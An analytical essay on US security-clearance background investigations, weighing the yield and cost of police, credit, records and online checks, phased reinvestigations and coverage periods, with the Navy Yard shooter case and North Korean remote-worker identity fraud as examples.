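Alexis joined the Navy Reserve in 2007 and left an arrest off the security questionnaire. A fingerprint search revealed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Yard shooter's personnel report left out gun-related details*. Alexis underwent the type of investigation used for military Secret clearances, which consisted of a national agency check, local agency checks and a credit report. This type of investigation cost $210 in 2014, compared with $3,959 for an SSBI. Between a fifth and a quarter of investigations for Secret access also needed a subject interview to resolve an issue, which cost another $550.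 In such an interview, Alexis told the investigator about a dispute with another man that had ended with "deflating the tires" of the man's car.

The police report would have exposed this account immediately, but nobody had it. OPM, which then ran most federal background investigations, had hired a contractor called USIS to do the work. ABC News' *US Official Makes 'Shocking' Admission About Navy Yard Shooting* (2013) reports testimony by OPM's acting director that USIS had not tried to get the report. OPM hadn't required it to. At a hearing published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *DC Navy Yard Shooting* (2014), Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, explained that Seattle had refused similar requests before, so USIS obtained a summary instead. The summary mentioned malicious mischief but no weapon. The FBI and Washington State had records of the arrest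 and the charges, but those didn't mention the gun either.

The credit report, by contrast, revealed debts that Alexis had not listed. The Navy's adjudicators granted the clearance in 2008 on condition that Alexis get financial counseling, deal with the debts and stay solvent. The warning letter required Alexis's commanding officer to make sure that Alexis complied, but there is no evidence that the officer did, and the adjudicators had no process for checking. The conditions covered only money because the Navy did not know that Alexis had fired a gun in a rage.

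In a yield study, this investigation might have looked like a success, because the fingerprint search found an arrest that Alexis had left off his questionnaire and he then admitted to damaging the tires. Under Carney's method, the reviewers would probably have marked the issue as disclosed by the subject. If USIS had obtained the police report, they might have marked it as adding nothing new, even though it contained the most important fact in the file. Carney's figures for undisclosed information may understate the value of police reports, because they measure whether a subject disclosed an issue but not whether the subject lied about its details.

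The case is good evidence that an arrest record can mislead without the police report, but weaker evidence that a background check could have prevented the shooting and saved 12 lives. The Defense Department concluded that a more thorough investigation "may have" given the Navy enough to deny the clearance, and Cummings said the arrest report would "perhaps" have done so. In the six years between the investigation and the attack, police arrested Alexis twice more, once for firing a gun, and the Navy recorded neither arrest in its security database. In August 2013, Alexis's employer noticed erratic behavior and temporarily suspended the clearance but reported nothing. The Defense Department also cautioned that clearance investigations are not designed to prevent this kind of violence.

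### When police don't cooperate

In 1980, the DCI Security Committee's working group warned that police were increasingly refusing to give their records to federal investigators. Congress passed a law in 1985 that required federal, state and local agencies to release criminal history records for clearance investigations, but it didn't solve the problem. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014), a staff report on the Washington Navy Yard shooting, found that OPM had a list of 450 police departments that did not cooperate, including those in New York, Baltimore, Newark, Washington and Seattle. The staff blamed the law for being vague about what departments had to share.

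The Defense Department suggested that another possible cause was investigators relying too heavily on central databases instead of going out to get the reports. For many people, these databases lack criminal records that a local check would find. Even when a search reveals an arrest, the file can look complete without the police report. The department recommended that OPM send adjudicators copies of the records instead of investigators' summaries. It also wanted OPM to identify which agencies refused to cooperate and why. An interagency task force later made recommendations for sharing police records, according to the White House's *Progress on Security and Suitability*.

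Private employers can expect even more trouble getting police records than federal investigators, who had a law supporting their requests, and they also face legal limits on what they may ask for. When a department won't release a report, the investigator can ask the subject for a detailed account and look for a court file, victim or witness to confirm it. The investigation file should at least state that the report is missing, so that the adjudicator doesn't mistake the subject's version for established fact.

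### Notices of new arrests

Under the rules in force in 2013, no one would have investigated Alexis again until 2017. The FBI now offers a service called Rap Back that could have alerted the government to the later arrests. The FBI keeps a cleared person's fingerprints, compares them with new ones that police send in, and notifies the agency responsible for the clearance if they match. ClearanceJobs' *Rap Back Notification in DISS and Your Clearance* (2026) describes the notices as nearly immediate.

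DCSA (2026) announced that it would extend Rap Back to cleared contractors in three phases. The first, beginning on April 1, 2026, covers people whose fingerprints DCSA has had on file since May 2018. The second covers those whose fingerprints the FBI has held since June 2010. The third covers people with no fingerprints on file, who will have to provide them, possibly at their employers' expense, but DCSA has not set a date. A contractor's employee with an older clearance, like Alexis, might have had to wait for a later phase.

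Rap Back is part of continuous vetting, which also draws on other records. According to the Performance Accountability Council, 78 percent of the people the government plans to cover were enrolled in continuous vetting by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026. The council aims to enroll everyone by September 2028, but it rated the government's progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because of delays in improving the system.

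The service has the same weakness as any other fingerprint search. The California Department of Justice tells agencies that they will receive notices only of events reported to the FBI. If the police cite the engineer for assault and release her without taking fingerprints, her agency won't hear about it. The department also warns that enrollment does not automatically cover applicants fingerprinted before their agency joined the service.

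Each notice also requires someone to get the police report and find out what happened. DCSA's backlog of investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in the quarter ending in June 2026, and the council listed follow-up on continuous vetting alerts as one cause. An agency that buys faster alerts without hiring people to pursue them could end up with thousands of records like the one the Navy had in 2008.

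Before the Navy Yard shooting, the Army tested automated checks on people who already held clearances, using a system that could search more than 40 government and commercial databases. In a sample of 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, the system identified 731 (22 percent) with adverse information that no one had reported. The information was serious for 99 of them, about 3 percent of the sample. The Army revoked the clearances of 55 and suspended the access of the other 44.

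That is a high return for a computer search. However, the Department of Defense doesn't explain how the Army chose the sample, and if it picked people who seemed likely to have problems, the rate among all clearance holders would be lower. The serious information included money problems, domestic abuse, drug abuse and prostitution, but it isn't broken down by database, so we can't tell how much came from criminal records and how much from credit reports.

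### Why credit reports moved up the ranking

Credit reports were among the weaker sources in 1980. On the survey's productivity index, where 1 is average, they scored 0.65 for all adverse information and 0.67 for cases resolved against the subject. That converts to roughly 119 adverse items from about 3,840 credit checks, or 3 per 100, compared with about 10 per 100 for police checks. Credit reports were the only source of roughly 6 items in cases resolved against the subject.

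In Carney's 1996 study, financial records had a total yield of 29 percent, compared with 30 percent for local agencies. Financial records revealed undisclosed information in 71 cases, more than twice as many as local agencies and more than any other source, including supervisors and coworkers. Medical records did so at a slightly higher rate, 7.3 percent compared with 7.2 percent for financial records, but investigators seldom obtained them.

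Carney sampled only people with issues, which raises the yield of every source and accounts for some of the increase in credit reports' yield from 3 to 29 percent. The size of that increase therefore means little. But the sampling should have raised the yield of police checks by about as much, so it can't explain why credit reports caught up with them.

A better explanation is that investigators in the 1990s had more money problems to find. In 1980, finances accounted for 149 of the 1,730 adverse items, or 9 percent. In Carney's sample, they were the first issue listed in 290 of the 1,028 cases, or 28 percent, more than any other issue. Crime's share fell from 17 to 7 percent. The share of money problems roughly tripled, and so did the yield of credit reports relative to police checks. The comparison is inexact because the 1980 figures count every item and Carney's count only the first issue,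 but the two increases are close enough that the change in the mix of problems could account for the whole change in the ranking.

The reason money problems became so common is less clear. Age may have played a part, since older people have had more time to borrow and fall behind. Half of the people in the 1980 survey were 29 or younger, while Carney excluded everyone under 28. Adjudicators may also have begun to take debt more seriously, or credit bureaus may have kept fuller records. Neither study has the data to separate these causes.

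Even in 1980, credit reports seemed to contain information that was hard to get elsewhere. They were the only source for about 42 of the 119 adverse items they revealed (35 percent), while police checks were the only source for about 26 percent of theirs. The working group was surprised that subjects supplied only 24 percent of the financial information in cases resolved against them, even counting polygraph examinations.

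The 1996 data show the same pattern. Subjects had failed to disclose the issue in 11 percent of cases where local agencies reported one, and in 25 percent of cases where financial records did. Some people were probably hiding their debts, but others may have forgotten an old bill or never learned that a creditor had reported it. An arrest is much harder to forget, so an undisclosed debt is weaker evidence of dishonesty than an undisclosed arrest. An investigator should ask about the debt before drawing any conclusion.

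Carney's figures on denials also seem to support credit checks. In the subset the team reviewed a second time, money problems figured in 17 of the 45 cases that ended in denial or resignation, more than any other issue. Personal conduct figured in 14 and drugs in 9. But the subset left out subjects who had given material information in a questionnaire or ordinary interview. This exclusion favors problems that appear in records, because investigators could prove them without the subject's help.

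The subset also includes 20 denials and resignations from polygraph cases. In 1980, the polygraph almost never revealed money problems. If that was still true in 1996, most of the 17 financial cases were among the other 25, which would make money the main issue in more than half of the cases decided without a polygraph. Carney doesn't give this breakdown or report how many of the 17 began with a credit report.

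### Whether debt predicts misconduct

Checking for debts is useful only if they help predict how a person will behave. The argument for checking is that someone who badly needs money may be more willing to steal or sell secrets, and that someone who ignores obligations to a bank may do the same to an employer. The argument against is that debt is common and often follows a divorce, an illness or a lost job, none of which makes a person untrustworthy.

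The yield studies end when the agency makes its decision, so they don't show whether the people denied would have done any harm. Money problems figured in 17 of Carney's 45 cases and in most of the 2017 denials because the guidelines list unpaid debts as a concern for adjudicators to consider. If the guidelines treated speeding tickets the same way, many people would be denied over speeding tickets.

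Even if debt does predict misconduct, it may be a poor reason to reject someone. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees have serious credit problems, and that 2 percent of those 200 will steal from the company, compared with 1 percent of the rest. If the company had refused to hire anyone with serious credit problems, it would have avoided 4 thieves but lost 196 honest employees, and it would still have hired the other 8 thieves.

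The company would do better to use the credit report to decide whom to question further. If questioning can separate people who lost a job from people who gamble or live beyond their means, the second group may be smaller and riskier. The federal guidelines similarly ask adjudicators to consider how a debt arose and whether the person is repaying it. But this works only if applicants answer truthfully, and one with something to hide can invent a medical emergency as easily as Alexis invented a harmless argument about a car.

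Credit reports are also better at revealing debt than unexplained wealth, which a spy might well have. In the 1980 survey, 22 of the 37 financial items in cases resolved against the subject concerned refusal to pay debts or other irresponsibility, 10 concerned excessive debt and 5 concerned personal bankruptcy. None concerned unexplained wealth or gambling. A credit report lists loans and payments, so an employee who secretly sold information and used the money to pay off her credit cards would look better on her next report.

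A credit report can also help investigators check the rest of the questionnaire, even if the debts themselves predict nothing. Alexis's report contained signs of schooling, addresses and possibly a job that he had left off the questionnaire. If an applicant has a student loan but listed no college, for instance, the investigator has a reason to ask about the missing years and perhaps another school or police department to contact. No one followed up on the discrepancies in Alexis's case in 2007, partly because the standards for that type of investigation didn't require anyone to verify education or employment.

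In fiscal year 2013, the Defense Department granted about 4,600 conditional clearances and waivers, some of them, like Alexis's, to people with debts. Researchers could have tested whether debts predict misconduct by following these debtors for several years and comparing their security violations, thefts and arrests with those of similar colleagues who had no debts. But the department's adjudicators had no system for tracking whether people met their conditions or what they did afterwards. Such a comparison would still miss the people whom adjudicators turned down because of their debts, who may have been the riskiest, but it would provide better evidence than another count of denials.

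## Identity, education, residence and employment records, and online searches

Birth certificates, college transcripts and leases rarely contain disqualifying information. Investigators collect them mainly to confirm a person's birthplace, degree and past addresses. Along with job records, they help establish that the person is who she claims to be. But the yield studies counted only how often these records exposed misconduct, which is not the main reason for collecting most of them.

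### How often the records exposed misconduct

In Carney's 1996 sample of people with issues, birth, residence and education records never revealed anything that the subject had withheld:

| Record | Cases checked | Total yield | Not disclosed by the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 909 | 2% | 0 |
| Residence | 556 | 4% | 0 |
| Education | 666 | 1% | 0 |
| Employment | 970 | 14% | 3.8% (37 cases) |

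Birth, residence and education records contained issue information 49 times, but the subject had disclosed the issue every time. Employment records, by contrast, revealed undisclosed issues in 37 cases, slightly more than the 33 for local police and court records. In all, 34 of the 37 employment issues came to light within the previous seven years.

Carney doesn't report how often personnel files and interviews with supervisors or coworkers revealed the same information. A company that already talks to former supervisors may therefore gain less from requesting the file than the 3.8 percent suggests.

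The 1980 survey ranked the records in a similar order. Its figures imply that about 4,700 checks of employment records produced about 184 adverse items, or 4 per 100, and about 3,800 checks of education records produced about 24, or fewer than 1 per 100. Of the employment items, 42 were in cases resolved against the subject, and employment records were the only source for about 6 of those 42. Only one item from education records was in such a case.

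Carney's zero counts don't prove that an employer can skip these checks. Even in a random sample of 666 people, finding no hidden problems in education records would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 220. Checking degrees may also discourage people from inventing them, just as police checks may encourage people to be honest about arrests.

The 1980 working group also expressly left identity out of its measure. The DCI Security Committee recognized that an investigation has "to assure continuity of identity" and gather positive evidence of trustworthiness, but its survey counted neither. Continuity of identity means that records over the years show the person interviewed is the same one who was born under that name, attended that college and held those jobs. When a college confirms a degree, the check has served its purpose, but a yield study counts it as finding nothing.

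The survey's form included a category for false identity, but adjudicators never used it in 5,204 cases. They did record four items in which investigators couldn't verify someone's life abroad. Impostors may have been that rare in the late 1970s, when almost everyone had to turn up for work in person. But the count would also leave out any impostor who wasn't caught.

### Stolen identities in remote hiring

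Remote work has made impostors a serious problem for technology companies. North Korea has thousands of IT workers who get jobs at Western companies under other people's names, and its government takes 85 to 90 percent of what they earn, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate of $800 million a year for the schemes as a whole.

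The workers rely on "laptop farms", usually homes in the United States where an accomplice keeps company laptops running. A worker abroad controls a laptop remotely and appears to be working from that address. On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests, the seizure of about 187 devices, and operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Prosecutors said two Americans had helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states, including cybersecurity companies (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*).

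The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes an even larger scheme, which used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Alger (2026) reports in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that an unidentified federal agency also hired a North Korean remote worker.

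Employers can lose far more than the salary they pay these workers. The FBI says the workers almost always take data out of the company, because most have to record their screens to document their work. Some also steal data deliberately and extort their employers.

A conventional background check can miss an impostor. Suppose someone applies for a remote job in a real engineer's name. The engineer's birth record is genuine, her credit is good and she has no police record, but none of this establishes that the applicant is the engineer.

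The FBI (2025) recommended several checks that could expose the impostor, and its 2026 notice added others. Neither notice gives figures on how often each check has caught someone. The last column below combines tactics that the FBI has described with some that follow from how the checks work:

| Check | What it could expose | How an impostor might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting schools and former employers directly | An invented degree or job | Claim the real person's degree and jobs |
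| E-Verify, which compares a new employee's details with government records | An invented person or mismatched details | Use a real person's details |
| A US passport or several identity documents | A poor forgery | Use better forgeries |
| In-person fingerprinting or drug test | An applicant who isn't in the country | Pay an American to attend |
| Video interviews, with images kept for comparison | A different person doing the job after the interview | Pay the same person to appear at later meetings |

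Contacting the college would work well against an impostor who had combined a stolen name with an invented career, but it would do little if the impostor had copied the engineer's real résumé, because her degree is real and the college would confirm it. Sending a photograph of the applicant to the college or a former supervisor would be a better test, if they were willing to look at it.

A search of FBI files can connect fingerprints to a name only if the person's prints are already on file. For everyone else, fingerprinting is useful mainly because somebody has to appear in person. That requirement has become less useful because North Korean workers now pay Americans to submit fingerprints, take urine tests, sit through interviews and verify false identities.

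Fortune (2025) reports that in one earlier case, an American named Chapman filled out identity forms for the workers and looked after their laptops. An employer that dealt with such a helper might have been in contact with a real American without knowing who was doing the work.

The company therefore has to confirm after hiring that the person who passed the identity check is the one using the laptop, which is much easier if she comes to the office. The FBI calls its version of this "identity in depth" and recommends combining weak signals throughout a person's employment, such as remote-control software on a laptop or frequent changes of bank account, because no single indicator is reliable.

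The FBI also warns that aggressive controls will flag many legitimate employees. Plenty of honest people change banks or use remote desktop software. Rejecting applicants whose names have appeared in these schemes is worse, since they may be victims of identity theft who are now looking for a job.

### Desk checks and visits

Most checks of an applicant's history take little effort. A registrar or personnel department can often confirm dates and degrees electronically, and the applicant can bring her passport to the office. The employer should find the college's or company's contact details independently, since a fraudulent applicant could supply an accomplice's phone number.

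Fieldwork costs far more, and the yield studies give little reason to use it for routine confirmation. On the 1980 survey's productivity index, where 1 is average, interviews with teachers and classmates scored 0.34 for adverse information and 0.40 in cases resolved against the subject. Education records scored even lower, at 0.13 and 0.02, but the interviews can require a trip to a campus.

Visiting a rental office for every subject is also hard to justify. Under the rules at the time of Carney's study, investigators checked residence records only at the subject's current address. A lease can confirm that the engineer rented an apartment there, but it can't rule out that the apartment is a laptop farm. The FBI advises sending a laptop only to the address on the employee's identity documents. This costs almost nothing, but an accomplice who lives at that address could defeat it.

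A visit is more useful when the desk checks leave a gap. If the engineer's college has closed and her first employer has gone out of business, it may be impossible to confirm several years of her life by email. An investigator could then show her photograph to a former classmate or colleague and ask whether she is the person they knew. This is narrower than the usual interview about her character and may need only one good witness.

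The FBI advises employers not to give anyone access to their systems until the background check is complete. It also identifies contract work as a common way in, because the company that uses the worker may have left the hiring to someone else. If a company checks its own employees carefully but accepts a contractor's staff without question, people can easily avoid its checks by working through the contractor.

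### Searches of public posts

An online search may turn up a post that reveals drug use or a professional profile that contradicts the job history on a questionnaire. Yet in May 2016 federal agencies were still not using social media in background investigations or asking applicants about their online identities, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Incorporating Social Media into Federal Background Investigations* (2016).

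That month, the Director of National Intelligence approved a directive permitting such searches. Evanina (2016), the government's counterintelligence chief, told Congress in *Administration Policy on Use of Social Media for Personnel Security Background Investigations* that investigators could collect only publicly available material, including anything the public could subscribe to or buy. They could not ask for passwords or make the subject log in to a private account. They also had to leave other people's information alone unless it raised a national security concern or they had to report a crime. According to Defense One's *Pentagon Wants to Automate Social-Media Checks on Clearance Holders* (2016), investigators also could not create shadow accounts to "friend" or follow the subject.

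The most detailed evidence comes from a pilot several years before the directive. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2010) released its records of the pilot after a Freedom of Information Act request. The company Corporate Risk International searched news archives, blogs, social networks and other public sources for information about 349 people who had consented. It found adverse information about 28 percent of them, according to GovLoop, a website for government employees.

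That figure is hard to compare with the yield of other sources. The company counted signs of illegal drug use as adverse, but also posts that gave too much detail about the person's private life, job or colleagues. Only 13 percent of the adverse findings suggested illegal activity. Adverse findings from social networks were most common among people aged 18 to 24, whom Carney's study left out.

The company also had trouble matching posts to people. It had names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers, but not the security questionnaires, and it often didn't know which email addresses or screen names people used. Its researchers compared ages, locations and photographs to rule out people with the same name. When they couldn't rule someone out, they counted the adverse finding anyway, which probably made the 28 percent too high. But the consent form warned people about the search,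 so some may have deleted embarrassing posts beforehand.

The pilot can't show what the searches would have added to a normal investigation. Its plan called for subjects who had already completed an SSBI, so ODNI could have compared the two sets of findings. But the company removed all identifying details from its results and never saw the applications. The company still recommended making online searches the first step in the clearance process. Because it sold such searches, its recommendation needs better evidence than the pilot provided.

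An NSA test on 175 of its own employees came slightly closer to measuring unique yield. About 45 percent of the searches returned information relevant to the agency's standards, and its director of security said some of this was new to the agency. Defense One gives no figure for how much was new or how serious it was.

Early results from the US immigration agency were less encouraging. After two small pilots with people seeking immigration benefits, the agency's head said there was "less there that is actually of screening value than you would expect", Courthouse News reports. Searches of public posts also miss private messages, which is where the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting had expressed their support for terrorism, according to the same article.

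OPM planned a much better test. Its acting director, Cobert (2016), told Congress that the agency would add commercial searches to real clearance investigations and measure what they revealed that traditional sources did not, as well as their effect on cost and speed. That would have produced a unique yield for social media that could be compared with those for police checks or former spouses, but Cobert had no results to report. At another hearing, the House Oversight Committee's chairman mocked a government study for concluding that social media "might be" valuable, but it is hard to conclude much more from these pilots.

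Evanina complained in 2016 that investigators still had no real way to identify "Bob Smith, who is really Tom Jones online", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Online searches cost an estimated $100 to $500 per person in the pilots, so including them in all of the roughly one million background checks a year would have cost $100 million to $500 million annually.

Corporate Risk International quoted $375 to $650 per person, depending on the number of people. At the lowest price and a hit rate of 28 percent, an agency would pay roughly $1,300 for each person with adverse information. If each of those people had one adverse finding, the agency would pay about $10,000 for each person with signs of possible illegal activity, and some of those findings would be about someone else with the same name. Better software has probably lowered the price since then, but cheaper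 searches could produce more false matches for someone to check.

Recent identity fraud has made online profiles less reliable as proof of who someone is. In 2025, the FBI advised employers to compare an applicant's photographs and contact details with the applicant's social media profiles. By October 2026, it was warning that North Korean workers pay to use other people's social media and professional networking accounts, many with years of genuine activity, and apply for jobs through them. An old account with hundreds of contacts may therefore belong to someone other than the applicant.

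Like credit reports, profiles can still reveal a job or school that an applicant left off her questionnaire. Corporate Risk International considered such omissions one of the most valuable things a search could find, but it could not look for them because it did not have the applications.

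## Staged and shortened investigations

An agency can limit its use of a source without dropping it. It can save its slowest interviews for cases where something else has raised a concern, and it can cover fewer years of everyone's past. US agencies have considered both approaches. In a trial of the first, investigators went back to closed cases to find out what they had missed.

### How phasing works

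Suppose the engineer has held her Top Secret clearance for several years and is due for a reinvestigation. In a phased investigation, investigators first review her questionnaire, her credit report, and federal, police and personnel files. They also interview her, a current supervisor or coworker, and any former husband. If none of these sources gives issue-relevant information, they close the case. Otherwise, they begin a second phase, in which they interview her listed references, developed references and neighbors and check her residence records. Kramer and colleagues compare this to medical screening, where the result of a first test determines whether a patient needs another.

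PERSEREC developed the method from its 2001 study of reinvestigations, in which the questionnaire, subject interview and credit report together flagged at least 87 percent of the files with issue-relevant information. The researchers tested several ways of dividing the sources into phases. They could have relied on the three best sources in the first phase, but they cautiously kept all except references, neighbors and residence records, which gave little information in general and especially little when the other sources had found nothing.

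Phasing also depends on what investigators count as a reason to continue. The Defense Security Service (DSS), formerly the Defense Investigative Service, used a long list of examples, including debts of at least $2,000 that were 90 days overdue, any falsification, a single alcohol-related arrest, and a single unconfirmed report of behavior that might indicate a psychological problem. Having close relatives abroad was not enough by itself.

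### The 2003 trial

In 2002, the Defense Department approved a one-year test with the support of the intelligence agencies. DSS conducted 15,668 phased reinvestigations in fiscal year 2003. It expanded 2,341 of them (15 percent) and closed the other 13,327 (85 percent) after the first phase.

The obvious danger is a problem that only friends or neighbors know about, since nothing in the first phase would lead investigators to them. To measure this risk, DSS reopened a random sample of 391 closed cases and carried out the checks it had skipped. Two evaluators, each with more than 30 years in counterintelligence, reviewed the files. In 387 cases the extra checks revealed nothing relevant. In the other four, they revealed the following:

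- References said that one person had married, or was about to marry, a British citizen.
- A neighbor thought another person might be behind on some bills, possibly because of a mix-up in the mail.
- A developed reference said that a third person spent a lot of money, which can be a sign of unexplained wealth.
- A developed reference had heard that a fourth person attended an alcohol program while stationed in Japan.

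The evaluators considered all of this "of limited security significance". That seems fair for the marriage and the bills. The remark about spending is harder to dismiss. It could mean nothing or be the most important lead in the sample, and credit reports are poor at revealing unexplained wealth. Kramer and colleagues don't report whether anyone followed it up.

Four cases out of 391 is 1.02 percent, slightly more than the "less than 1%" that Kramer and colleagues report. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.6 percent. If the same rate held across all 13,327 unexpanded cases, DSS would have missed relevant information in about 136 of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 40 to 350.

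Most of these would presumably be minor too, but the sample is too small to rule out serious ones. Finding no serious problem in 391 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.8 percent, or roughly 100 of the 13,327. A check meant to catch something as rare as espionage could be failing, and the failure might not show up in a sample of this size.

The sample also came only from the 2,233 cases, out of 15,668, that DSS closed in the first half of the year. These cases took no more than six months, so they may have been simpler than the ones that took longer. If so, the number of missed cases would be higher than 136.

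### What phasing saved

Kramer and colleagues estimate that phasing reduced the cost of the year's reinvestigations by 22 percent. They reached this figure in three steps:

1. A 1999 DSS study of 112,928 reinvestigations found that interviews with listed references, developed references and neighbors made up about 42 percent of the cost. The study had no cost data for residence records.
2. In 2002, a rule change let one person count as more than one kind of reference, so a friend who lived next door could also count as a neighbor. The researchers estimated that this reduced the average number of these interviews from 3.8 per case to 2.4, or 63 percent of the old number. They multiplied 42 percent by 63 percent to get 26 percent.
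3. DSS skipped the interviews in 85 percent of cases, and 85 percent of 26 percent is 22 percent.

The second step contains an error that makes phasing look less effective. If a reinvestigation used to cost $100, including $42 for these interviews, the rule change lowers the cost of the interviews to about $26.50 and the total to about $84.50. The interviews are therefore 31 percent of the new total, and skipping them in 85 percent of cases saves about 27 percent of that total.

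Other assumptions probably make the estimate too high. DSS may have needed fewer interviews than average for the simple cases it didn't expand, in which case it saved less by skipping them. The calculation also includes proportional savings on office space and supervision, which would take time to appear, if they appear at all. A saving of about a quarter seems reasonable.

The saving also depends little on how readily investigators expand a case. In earlier PERSEREC research, 23 percent of Defense Department reinvestigations had issue-relevant information in first-phase sources, compared with the 15 percent that DSS expanded. By Kramer and colleagues' method, expanding 23 percent would still have saved 20 percent of the cost.

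The two evaluators would have expanded 21 of the 391 cases that DSS had closed. In one, the person had denied having seriously overdue debts, but the credit report showed two. In another, divorce records contained an allegation of heavy drinking and violence. Expanding these 21 cases would have caught three of the four misses and reduced the saving by only about one percentage point.

That is a very good trade-off, though hindsight may have made the result look better. The evaluators had the reopened files, including the later interviews, when they judged whether the first phase had contained a warning.

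They also thought 42 of a separate set of 214 cases that DSS had expanded hadn't needed a second phase. One person had merely forgotten to mention a trip to Korea for a military exercise, and another had been confused with someone arrested in Arizona. But closing all 42 early would have missed a listed reference's report that one person had been treated for depression. That person had mentioned only marriage counseling.

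Kramer and colleagues don't report how often the second phase revealed anything in the cases that DSS expanded. The trial therefore shows that skipping the interviews in clean cases loses little, but it doesn't show how much investigators gain by doing them in the remaining 15 percent of cases.

### The cost of each component

Phasing saves money because interviews with acquaintances take up so much of an investigator's time. Wiskoff and Crawford (1995), in *Estimating Costs of Personnel Security Investigations Conducted by the Defense Investigative Service*, calculated what each type of investigation cost. The agency's own estimates were clearly wrong, since they added up to $188 million for fiscal year 1992, when the agency had only $152 million to spend on investigations.

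Wiskoff and Crawford used investigators' time reports and a survey of completed cases to divide the actual budget. An SSBI cost an average of $1,177 that year, and a Top Secret reinvestigation cost $616. Each hour that investigators spent on interviews or records cost about $106, because it also had to cover travel, report writing, supervision and offices. Applying that rate to the parts of an SSBI gives these figures:

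| Component | Average number per SSBI | Investigator hours per SSBI | Approximate cost per SSBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject interviews | 1.1 | 1.9 | $198 |
| Interviews with other people | 15.4 | 6.5 | $686 |
| Records checks | 6.3 | 2.1 | $222 |
| Local agency checks | 6.3 | 0.3 | $36 |
| National agency checks | 1.7 | none | $31 |
| Credit checks | 1.0 | none | $3 |

Interviews with other people accounted for 58 percent of the cost. Each took only about 25 minutes, but an investigation averaged 15.4 of them, including 3.8 that investigators logged as "negative", which presumably means that they tried and got nothing. The true cost of these interviews may be even higher, because the calculation spreads travel across all components in proportion to time, and finding a neighbor at home probably takes more driving than the average task.

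These prices are more than 30 years old, but their ratios are still informative. Among people with issues, Carney found that financial records revealed undisclosed information in 7.2 percent of cases, local agency checks in 3.3 percent and neighbors in 2.3 percent. At 1992 prices, finding one case with undisclosed information would have cost an agency about $45 through credit checks, about $1,100 through local agency checks and at least $1,900 through neighbors, assuming only one interview per case. All three costs would be higher for applicants in general, most of whom have no issues.

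The same data allow a rough estimate of how much DSS saved in 2003 for each case in which it missed information. A Top Secret reinvestigation cost $667 in fiscal year 1993, so a 26 percent saving is about $173 per case. Over 13,327 unexpanded cases, that comes to $2.3 million, or about $17,000 for each of the estimated 136 cases with missed information. Few agencies would pay that much per case for a neighbor's guess that someone was behind on her bills, but they might if one of the 136 people were a spy.

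### Looking back fewer years

Another way to save money is to cover a shorter period. If the police arrested the engineer nine years ago, an investigation that covers ten years should find the arrest, but one that covers seven may not. The DCI Security Committee's 1980 survey measured this by asking adjudicators how far back an investigation had to go to find each adverse item. The table shows the share of cases that contained something older than each limit:

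| Years covered | Cases with adverse information | Cases resolved against the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 22% |
| 7 | 17% | 11% |
| 10 | 9% | 3% |
| 15 | 4% | 0% |

On these figures, reducing the period from ten years to seven raises the share of unfavorable decisions at risk from 3 to 11 percent, or 24 of the 228 unfavorable cases with a recorded date. Probably fewer than 24 depended on the old information, because the working group dated each case by its oldest item. An applicant with a nine-year-old theft and a current drug habit, for example, counts as a loss under a seven-year limit, even though investigators would still have found the drug habit and the agency might well have turned her down for it.

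Investigators also looked beyond the official time limit when they found a possible problem, going back as far as they needed to. About 16 percent of the cases with adverse information involved something older than the period the agency had set out to cover. A shorter limit would therefore mainly cause investigators to miss old problems that have left no recent trace.

Carney's 1996 study seems to make a much stronger case for seven years, but its result depends heavily on how Carney counted cases. Investigators could develop the issue within seven years in 97.6 percent of cases, so cutting the last three years would appear to lose only 2.4 percent. But Carney counted a case as needing no coverage at all whenever the subject had provided the issue information. This applied to 834 of the 1,021 cases, so the percentage was bound to be high however old the problems were.

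Counting the cases that way assumes people would disclose as much in a shorter investigation. That may be true if the questionnaire still asks about older events. If it covers only seven years, an honest applicant has no reason to mention an arrest from nine years ago, and investigators have no reason to look for it.

The other 187 cases, in which the subject hadn't provided the information, are a better guide. An investigation covering only seven years would have missed 25 of them, or 13.4 percent, which is much closer to the 17 percent in the 1980 survey. Carney's combined figures for witnesses, local agencies and other non-federal records are similar, with about 15 percent of the contacts that produced issue information needing more than seven years of coverage. Those contacts include ones that only confirmed what the subject had disclosed. The two studies therefore agree more closely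 than the 97.6 percent suggests.

The evidence on denials is weaker. In Carney's subset, 6 of the 45 cases that ended in denial or resignation (13 percent) needed an investigation that went back more than seven years. Without the polygraph cases, the figure was 1 of 25 (4 percent). Carney suggests that investigators in the polygraph cases had gone further back to verify what people had already confessed, so the smaller figure may better reflect what a shorter limit would miss. But even in a random sample, 1 in 25 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 20 percent.

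Carney concluded that the data could support a limit of either seven or ten years. The data better support different limits for different sources. In the 1980 survey, police checks were by far the most productive field source of information at least seven years old, scoring more than 3 on the productivity index, while no other field source reached 2. In 1992 a local agency check took an investigator about three minutes, so covering fewer years saves very little time. Interviews take far longer, and former supervisors and coworkers rarely revealed old problems that the subject had hidden.

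According to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes regulations, federal rules require local police checks covering ten years wherever the subject lived, worked or studied for at least six months.

### Clearing people without an adjudicator

Adjudication also takes time, and most files contain little for an adjudicator to decide. Crawford and Riedel, in *Screening of Personnel Security Investigations*, describe a 1995 test of whether the Defense Investigative Service could clear the easy cases itself. Its analysts sorted 12,212 completed investigations by the seriousness of any derogatory information. They then sent every case to an adjudicator as usual, which allowed the researchers to compare the two judgments:

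| Analyst's rating | Cases | Denied or revoked | Adjudicator needed more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2,896 | 1 | 16 |
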